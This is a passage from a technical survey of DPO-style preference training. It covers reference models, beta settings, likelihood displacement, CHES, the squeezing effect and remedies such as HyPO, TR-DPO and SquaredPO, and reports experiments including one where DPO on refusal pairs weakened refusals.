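Papers use beta inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues define it as the inverse of the KL coefficient, then write the optimal policy once with βr and once with r/β. Only r/β agrees with their loss, so their beta is actually the usual KL coefficient, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. In SimPO, which has no reference model, beta only scales the reward. Typical values are 2 to 2.5, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, report that 10 sometimes works better. These values are not comparable with a DPO beta of 0.1.

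Identity preference optimization (IPO), another variant, also pushes the relative margin upward, but toward a finite target. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives its loss as the squared difference between the relative margin and 1/(2β). With a β of 0.01, the target is 50 nats, so a pair with a reference error of 60 nats would stay wrong at IPO's optimum even if every rater agreed with the label.

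### Ways to weaken the hold

The reference margin enters the loss as a single number, so most remedies effectively change that number. The table shows each change applied to a pair with a reference margin of −10 and a beta of 0.1.

| Change | Reference margin in the loss | Optimal margin at 70% agreement | Agreement needed to reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | −10 | −1.5 | 73% |
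| Halve the reference margin | −5 | +3.5 | 62% |
| Use a better reference model, with a margin of −4 | −4 | +4.5 | 60% |
| Train to the optimum at 70% agreement, then reset the reference | −1.5 | +6.9 | 54% |
| Set negative reference margins to zero | 0 | +8.5 | 50% |
| Drop the reference margin on all pairs | 0 | +8.5 | 50% |

Chen and colleagues tested the scaling approach by multiplying the reference margin by a factor between 0 and 2, in steps of 0.25, and training Pythia 2.8B for five epochs at each setting. When the factor was large, models with higher ranking accuracy also had higher win rates. But among the models that had moved furthest from their starting parameters, the two measures diverged, as they had during ordinary DPO training.

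SimPO drops the reference altogether. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a target margin that the preferred response has to exceed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents this as a way to make the ranking in the loss agree with the ranking by likelihood, which DPO often fails to do. The agreement holds only for likelihood per token, so a short rejected response can still be more probable in total.

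SimPO removes the reference model from the loss, but a SimPO run still starts from the same SFT model, with the same wrong rankings, and has a limited number of steps to change them. In experiments on the values that models express, SimPO even moved models less than DPO did.

### What the reference protects

Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the responses that a model could write. For the rest, the optimal policy relies on the reference model. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay exactly as they were in the reference model, so fluent text remains much more likely than gibberish even if no pair compares the two.

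Liu and colleagues prove that dropping the reference from the DPO loss without a substitute is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β) alone, so any string of tokens with the same reward as a good answer would be just as likely. A reward that comes only from pairs of reasonable responses may do little to rule such strings out.

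They also trained Mistral 7B with this objective. At its best setting, the reference-free model ranked 69.7 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.5 per cent for the best DPO model. But its win rate was lower, at 12.8 per cent against 16.3, and its responses were longer, averaging 745 tokens against 359 for DPO and 205 before either kind of training. Reference-free training had lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token on both preferred and rejected responses, while DPO kept a clearer difference between them.

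This is good evidence that the reference helps in DPO, but it doesn't show that a reference is the only way to get the benefit. SimPO, which has no reference model, addresses the same problem with length normalization. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO when both started from SFT versions of base models (34.7 to 24.8 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B) but was slightly behind when they started from instruction-tuned models. They suggest that length explains the difference, since the base models trained on pairs whose lengths differed more. They also describe SimPO as less robust and more prone to forgetting earlier abilities.

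The reference model can also protect against bad labels. If a rater has marked the worse response as preferred by mistake, the reference model's ranking may be correct, and the fading gradient limits how much the trained model learns from the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes this protection on pessimistic pairs, so it may amplify label noise more than DPO does.

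### Keeping a reference but changing it

HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, sets negative reference margins to zero. On pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, it is identical to DPO. On pessimistic pairs, which the reference model ranks incorrectly, it uses the policy margin alone, so the gradient weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. The change takes one line of code and has almost no effect on training time.

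TR-DPO, a method from Gorbatovski and colleagues, instead updates the reference model during training. In the hard version, the current policy replaces the reference after a set number of steps. In the soft version, each step moves the reference's parameters part of the way toward the policy's. A hard update resets all relative margins to zero and all gradient weights to 0.5, so pairs that had stopped affecting the policy can affect it again. If training reached the optimum before each update, two rounds would have the same optimum as one round with half the beta.

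The TR-DPO experiments suggest that how a model moves away from the original matters, as well as how far it moves. GPT-4 rated the coherence, helpfulness and other qualities of responses from Pythia 2.8B models trained with various betas. At large KL divergences from the original model, TR-DPO scored higher than DPO at the same divergence, so lowering DPO's beta alone did not match TR-DPO. The gains were less consistent in larger Pythia models. On summarization, the soft version of TR-DPO lost more comparisons with DPO than it won at both 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

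Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, uses a better reference from the start. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then trains the original SFT model again with the finished model as the reference. This changes the pairs' initial weights. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the first run moved a pair's log-probability margin from −8 to +12. The pair starts the second run with a weight of σ(2), or 0.88. A pair that the first run moved the wrong way, from −8 to −10, starts at 0.45.

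Pre-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the model has already been able to learn, and less to those that resisted. It still raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points across four models. More training alone doesn't explain the gain, because a second epoch of ordinary DPO took the same computation and gave worse results. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the win rate was 36.3 per cent after one epoch of DPO, 35.2 after two, and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

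A stronger reference doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model reached a win rate of 20.3 per cent when trained with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference, compared with 16.3 per cent when it served as its own reference. With the much stronger Llama 3 70B Instruct, it reached only 15.4 per cent. Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with the Llama reference and fell below its starting point with the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, though two models and two references are limited evidence for a general rule.

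The best beta is larger with a suitable reference. It rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and from 0.005 to 0.2 in Pan and colleagues' experiments on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. This fits the formula for the optimum, because when the reference makes fewer errors, correcting the rest takes less evidence and staying close to the reference does less harm.

Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, training the small model on the large one's outputs, and then apply preference training. Cha and Cho conclude that the small model can be a poor reference for preferences that call for rare behaviours, because distillation tends to remove them. They got higher rewards by doing preference training before distillation, both in a simulation with simple distributions and with small SmolLM2 language models. The language-model test somewhat favoured this order,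 because the target behaviour came from the larger model, which was the reference when preference training came first.

Yuan and colleagues compared several of these remedies in the same setup. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
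| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

HyPO has the highest figure in every column, partly because of clipping and partly because these runs also used a SimPO-trained reference model and an extra target margin of 10 nats. When Yuan and colleagues removed both additions on Llama 3, the average advantage over DPO fell from 8.9 points to 4.7, so clipping alone accounts for about half the gain.

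A better reference can't solve the whole problem. Even when the reference was a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO, about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs were pessimistic. Part of that figure is probably due to response length, because it is based on total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on averages per token.

In the most direct test of premature satisfaction, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with HyPO under identical settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs ended at 55.9 per cent for DPO and 60.4 per cent for HyPO. HyPO's responses also won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO's. The gain in ranking accuracy is small compared with what the simple calculation predicts. With a beta of 0.1, clipping should let training reverse an error of 50 nats in about a twenty-fifth of the steps it would otherwise take, but HyPO still ranked about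 40 per cent of the pairs wrongly. The calculation assumes that each pair trains alone and that a given gradient weight always moves the margin by the same amount. At least one of those assumptions must be badly wrong for many of these pairs.

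## Why does the preferred response lose probability when the two responses are alike?

How far a given gradient weight moves the margin depends on how similar the two responses are from the model's point of view. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g⁻ the gradient of the rejected one's. A small DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, and the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

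$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\propto\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\propto\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the matching components of two vectors and adds the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The margin changes by the difference between the two expressions, ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so a small step on a single pair never shrinks its margin. But the preferred response loses probability whenever ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖².

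Similar gradients also make the margin grow slowly. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses are "Female." The two gradients cancel exactly, so DPO learns nothing from the pair. In an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, the inner product of the two gradients was positive for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback's test pairs. In those pairs, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred response's, though not always by enough to cause a net drop.

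### Displacement with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues check for likelihood displacement by comparing the preferred response's log-probability at the start and end of training. They call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses.

Their simplest experiment used single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After SFT on one-word answers, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, then repeated this with other prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over the runs.

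| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
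| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. When Llama's "Yes" fell to 0.03, most of its probability went to "yes", a change that makes no difference to a user.

These figures overstate the problem, because most of them measure a decline from a peak reached during training. In four of the six rows, the preferred token ended with a higher probability than it had at the start, so those cases are not displacement by the start-to-end definition. Gemma's "No" ended 0.84 higher on average and Llama's "Sure" 0.86 higher.

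The clearest harmful case is OLMo trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 across all eight runs in which the loss fell steadily. This shift was temporary. After 25 steps, the probability of "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90, which left little for "Yes". In Gemma and Llama, each token with a different meaning was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in only one or two runs.

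The experiment still shows that several proposed causes of displacement are not necessary. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, long responses and the SFT stage. Here the preferred token lost probability in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair of single-token responses, and similar falls occurred without the SFT stage.

### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

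The network computes a vector from the text, called the hidden embedding, h. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding W, and the token's score is the inner product of W and h. The gradient of the pair's margin with respect to h is the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, W⁺ − W⁻. A training step therefore moves h in that direction, which also raises the score of every other token whose unembedding points the same way.

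Suppose a model has only three tokens and two-dimensional vectors. The first dimension roughly separates negative answers from positive ones. "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the dispreferred one, so training moves h along (−1, 0.1) − (−1.5, 0) = (0.5, 0.1).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in score | Change in log-probability, to first order | Probability after a full step |
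|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.1) | 60% | −0.49 | −0.27 | 40% |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | 10% | −0.75 | −0.53 | 5% |
| Yes | (1, 0.1) | 30% | +0.51 | +0.73 | 55% |

Each token's score changes by the inner product of its unembedding with (0.5, 0.1). Subtracting the probability-weighted average of these changes gives the first-order change in log-probability. That average is 0.6 × (−0.49) + 0.1 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 0.51 = −0.216. The last column is calculated by moving h by the full (0.5, 0.1), which is too large a step for the first-order figures to hold exactly.

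The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.26, so the loss falls. But "Never" is a more extreme version of "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it toward "Yes".

The effect depends on which response is preferred, as well as on how similar the two are. If "Never" were preferred over "No", every first-order change would reverse sign and "Yes" would lose score. With "No" preferred over "Yes", the direction is (−2, 0) and the first-order change for "No" is +1.1. "No" loses score in the original pair because its inner product with "Never" (1.5) is larger than its inner product with itself (1.01).

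The example leaves out one force by holding the unembeddings fixed. When training changes them too, the preferred token's log-probability gains a further term,

$$\big(1-\pi(y^+\mid x)+\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2,$$

which is never negative. To produce the starting probabilities above without any other inputs, h would need a length of about 20, and this term would easily outweigh the −0.27. The example therefore explains how "Yes" can gain, but whether that force wins in a real model is a matter for experiment. Razin and colleagues also prove the reverse case: if h stays fixed and only the unembeddings train, a single-token preferred response can never lose probability. For this reason they doubt that the squeezing effect, which earlier work derived with h fixed, fully explains displacement.

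Their analysis also suggests why probability can shift to unrelated tokens. W⁺ − W⁻ splits into a part along W⁺ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger in every model and pair they checked, so tokens could gain probability from the training step without resembling the preferred one.

Other training pairs can lower the preferred response's probability further. Suppose the preferred answer to one prompt is "Yes", and a pair for a second prompt prefers "Sure" over "Never". The hidden embeddings of different prompts usually have positive inner products, so training on the second pair also raises the probability of "Sure" on the first prompt. If "Sure" is already more likely than "Never" there, "Yes" loses probability, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other.

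### Measuring similarity in whole responses

A long response has a hidden embedding at every position, and all positions share the same unembeddings. Lowering a token's score at one position therefore also lowers it at positions with similar hidden embeddings. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

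$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

CHES simplifies a longer formula by setting all of its coefficients to 1. In the full formula, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. On average, just over 69 per cent of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets examined, so the simplification is crude. The theory also treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and describes only the immediate effect of a training step.

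The main evidence for CHES is therefore how well it predicts displacement. Razin and colleagues scored the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, which takes one pass through the data and no training. They then trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores perfectly matched the order of the log-probability changes in every model. The log-probability of preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell sharply in those with high scores. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

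Razin and colleagues also ranked pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and by the inner product of the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither ranking separated out the pairs responsible for the loss of probability. With either measure, the preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few falls were small.

Length may account for part of CHES's success. Over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, and the comparison did not test length separately. A second version of CHES corrects for length by averaging each response's hidden embeddings instead of summing them.

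### When training to refuse produces compliance

Razin and colleagues tested the practical consequences on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

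DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No other training goal, such as helpfulness, competed with refusal. When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO trains the model to prefer one wording over the other. But lowering the probability of the worse refusal also lowered that of the better one, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

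The size of the fall depends partly on the harsh training setup. Razin and colleagues used only about 370 training prompts and the largest learning rate they tried at which the loss still decreased, which was 50 times the rate in their CHES tests. The experiment shows that displacement can undo safety training, but not how often this happens under ordinary settings.

They then compared ways to prevent it:

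- Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, or about 18 pairs, raised the refusal rate.
- Adding an SFT term on the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less. They had tried three strengths for this term and kept the best.
- Training on human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer from a variety of models, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

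Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 per cent, but with larger shares the refusal rate fell again. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. When the categories are this clear, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by it improves general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as an open problem and proposes searching for small parameter changes that raise the preferred response's probability and lower the rejected one's.

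### Changing the balance between the two gradients

Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement. Other remedies keep these pairs but give the preferred response more weight or the rejected response less. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 1, ‖g⁻‖² is 2 and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is 1.2. The table shows the first-order changes in log-probability, in arbitrary units.

| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
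| DPO | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| DPO with the rejected term multiplied by 0.75 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| DPO plus an SFT term half as strong | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| DPO plus an SFT term 20 times as strong | +19.8 | +23.2 | −3.4 |

An SFT term adds −α log π(y⁺ | x) to the loss, which always acts to raise the log-probability of the preferred response. But it also acts to shrink the margin in exactly the cases where DPO lowers the preferred response, which are those where ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². In these cases, raising the log-probability of the preferred response raises that of the rejected one even more.

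The last row is a common setting. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that with a beta of 0.1 and an α of 1, the SFT term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The ratio is 20 at the start of training, when the gradient weight is 0.5, and it grows as the DPO gradient shrinks, so the SFT term can move the model far from the reference. With a much smaller α, the loss behaves almost like ordinary DPO.

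DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. The penalty is inside the sigmoid, so its gradient shrinks along with the rest. Cho and colleagues object that a policy can still reach a low DPOP loss by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the preferred one.

Their method, Bounded-DPO, removes this option by replacing π(y⁻ | x) in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x). The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x), which limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the preferred response must keep at least a share 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ at 0.5, it can lose at most half, or 0.69 nats. However, the proof covers training on a single pair, and in a full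 dataset the loss on one pair can rise while the total falls.

DPO-Shift follows the approach in the table's second row, multiplying the rejected response's term by a factor below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the inner product is positive, this leaves the preferred response more probable after one step than DPO does, though the margin usually grows less. They recommend a factor close to 1. In their experiments on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the method raised the probability of preferred responses and could beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. When both responses begin with the same text, DPO's gradients on that text cancel, but the smaller weight on the rejected response leaves a net gradient that raises the text's probability.

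### Evidence from models that read images

The two responses in a preference pair for a vision-language model often share much of their content, because both describe the same picture. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that lowering the probability of a faulty description also lowers the probability of the correct details it shares with the better one. The model then relies more on what usually appears in text and less on the image.

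Their method, ACPO, multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor that changes during training. The reward is beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference. The target margin is 0.1 per token, counted over both responses, so two 100-token responses have a target of 20. If the preferred reward is 2 and the rejected reward is −25, the factor is (2 − 20)/(−25), or 0.72. The factor stays near 1 until the pair reaches its target and then shrinks, which weakens the push against the rejected response.

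Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 pairs. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. On MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following, the larger model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO.

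The results are stronger evidence for the method than for displacement as the cause. Under DPO, the average reward of the preferred responses rose early in training and then declined, but it ended at about +2. With a beta of 0.1, their average log-probability was therefore about 20 nats higher than under the reference model, so by the start-to-end definition no displacement had occurred on average. Under ACPO, the average reward ended near +10. ACPO's advantage may come from this larger gain on the preferred responses, from a weaker downward push on the rejected ones, or from both. The training data are also private, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison exactly.

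### Displacement at the optimum

So far the fall has come from the path that training takes. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, argue that the choice of divergence matters even for a policy that optimizes its objective perfectly. The KL penalty belongs to a family of the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

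For KL, f(t) is t log t. The RLHF objective applies the penalty to every possible response. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. The loss is the same in both cases because it uses only those responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly notes that two policies can improve the same DPO loss while moving probability to very different places.

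The second objective does not penalise probability given to responses outside the dataset. If one of those responses has at least as high a reward as the responses in the pair, the optimal policy keeps neither response in the pair above the point where f is smallest. Since f(t) = t log t, that point is t = 1/e, where the derivative, log t + 1, is zero. Both responses, including the preferred one, therefore keep at most 37 per cent of their original probability.

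Pipano and colleagues propose choosing an f whose minimum is at 1 or higher. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which replaces β log t in the DPO loss with (β/t) log t. When a preferred response falls to half its original probability, its effective β doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference.

Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for four epochs to summarize Reddit posts, with either DPO or SquaredPO. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8 per cent after one epoch, 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6 and 51.0.

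SquaredPO thus prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved on the starting model. The form of its loss may explain both results. With the beta of 0.01 used here, if the preferred response's log-probability stays the same, the SquaredPO gradient is almost zero once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6 nats, while DPO's gradient weight is still 0.485. SquaredPO may therefore work largely by stopping training early on each pair.

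Pipano and colleagues state several limits. They prove that a minimum at 1 or higher is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Preferred responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO. The theory concerns optimal policies and doesn't show that DPO training approaches the harmful optimum. They tested performance with one model and one training dataset, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They used standard DPO settings, so tuning these for SquaredPO might improve its results.

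### When displacement is harmless

Sometimes the preferred response should lose probability. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 20 per cent, the rejected one 10 per cent and a third response 70 per cent, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2. With a beta of 1, the optimal RLHF policy lowers the preferred response to 9 per cent, because the third response has a higher reward and rises to 89 per cent. This can easily happen when the preferred response comes from a weaker model, since the label only means that it was preferred to one alternative.

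Displacement also tends to do little harm when a prompt has many good answers, because the lost probability can easily go to another good answer. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well despite it. Zephyr fits this view, since it had a high win rate even after its preferred responses became much less likely.

The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one, and Razin and colleagues suggest that this accounts for earlier reports of DPO lowering scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. A model can word a refusal in many ways, but displacement was still harmful there because training weakened refusals as a group. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the log-probabilities of the pair, and so has to sample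 new responses from the trained model and check which have become more common.

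## What happens when training pushes down a response the model already finds unlikely?

DPO lowers the rejected response's probability even when the model would almost never write that response. Because that response has little probability to lose, most of the effect falls on other responses. Probability shifts to the response the model already favours and away from nearly all others, often including the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It is a second cause of likelihood displacement, alongside the similar embeddings that CHES measures.

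### How one update changes other predictions

Ren and Sutherland start from a general question: if a model takes a gradient step on one example, u, how does its prediction on another example, o, change? For a single output token and a learning rate η, the answer is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,G(u).$$

The formula follows from the chain rule, and its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

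G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores. In SFT it equals π(· | u) − e, where e is a vector with a 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else. If the target token has a probability of 0.3, its entry in G is −0.7, so the step raises its score with a strength of 0.7. The step lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability.

K measures how similarly the network processes the two examples. It consists of inner products between the gradients of the scores on o and on u, and it is large when the parameter changes that alter one set of scores also alter the other. For example, when a network is learning to read handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because it processes the two images similarly.

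The term A depends only on the model's current probabilities on o. It converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average change from each score's change, which keeps the probabilities summing to one.

In a longer response, the formula applies at each position, with the prompt and the earlier tokens as the context. The effects of all the positions in the training response add up. DPO trains on two responses, so it has two terms:

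$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\big[K(o,u^+)\,G^+-K(o,u^-)\,G^-\big],\qquad G^{\pm}=\beta w\,\big(\pi(\cdot\mid u^{\pm})-e^{\pm}\big).$$

Here w is DPO's gradient weight, which shrinks as the relative margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares the decomposition to an analysis of forces, in which G supplies the force and K and A shape it.

Before the common factor βw is applied, the upward push on a preferred token weakens as the token becomes more likely, while the downward push on a rejected token strengthens as the token becomes less likely. A preferred token with a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of only 0.1, but a rejected token at 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99. Only w limits the downward push, and w shrinks slowly when β is 0.1.

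### Squeezing in a softmax

Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a simple classifier with fixed features, in which only the output layer trains. A downward step of size s on token y changes the score of each token i by s·pᵢ, and changes the score of y by a further −s. The new probabilities are

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\,s(p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y])}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\,s(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y])}}.$$

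Every token except y gains score, and the most likely one gains the most. The table shows one step of size 1 that pushes down token D.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Before dividing by the sum | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 1.780 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.174 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

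The third numerical column sums to 2.000, so normalizing halves every entry. B lost two fifths of its probability even though its score rose and the step did not target it. A gained 0.090, only 0.008 of it from D. If B were the preferred response, its margin over D would have grown from 2.7 to 3.8, so a preference loss would have fallen despite B's lower probability.

A gains and D loses at any step size. A's multiplier is the largest of the four and D's is the smallest, and the sum in the denominator is a weighted average of all the multipliers. For the tokens in between, the outcome depends on the whole distribution. When the step is small, a token other than y gains only if

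$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y.$$

The threshold here is 0.654, which only A's probability exceeds. The threshold rises when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected token is less likely. If the step pushes down A instead of D, the threshold is −0.136 and every other token gains probability. If all tokens are equally likely before the step, the lost probability spreads evenly among the other tokens.

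Ren and Sutherland ran the same comparison with 50 classes. The model gave the most probability to classes 5 to 11, with class 11 the highest. Pushing down class 11 moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, raised class 11 and sharply lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeats these cases, but the largest change it reports when the target is very unlikely is only about three in a million. This would happen if one token already had almost all the probability, because its probability could barely rise further.

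### When the upward push cancels the effect

The calculation so far leaves out the preferred response. If both tokens follow the same text, the probability terms in the two pushes cancel, leaving only +1 on the preferred token's score and −1 on the rejected token's. The next table starts from the same four probabilities and compares steps of size 1.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
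| Before any step | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Raise B (SFT) | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| Lower D | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Raise B and lower D in the same context | 0.639 | 0.326 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Lower A | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

When both pushes act in the same context, B's probability more than doubles and isn't squeezed. Razin and colleagues showed that in this single-token case, the preferred response can't lose probability while the hidden embeddings stay fixed.

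Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ. In a pair of long responses, the contexts differ once the wording does, and the cancellation is only partial from then on. The formula for G suggests that the downward pushes then tend to be stronger. After SFT, the model already predicts many of the preferred response's tokens well, so their upward pushes are weak, while the pushes against unlikely rejected tokens are close to full strength. This is a plausible explanation for a net squeeze, but it doesn't prove that one occurs. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

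### What happened to tracked responses

To see whether real models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 random examples from HH-RLHF and, separately, 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of text, including rewrites of both responses by ChatGPT, answers to other prompts, and the preferred response with its words shuffled. The trends were similar across models and datasets.

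| Text | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Falls, sometimes after a brief rise |
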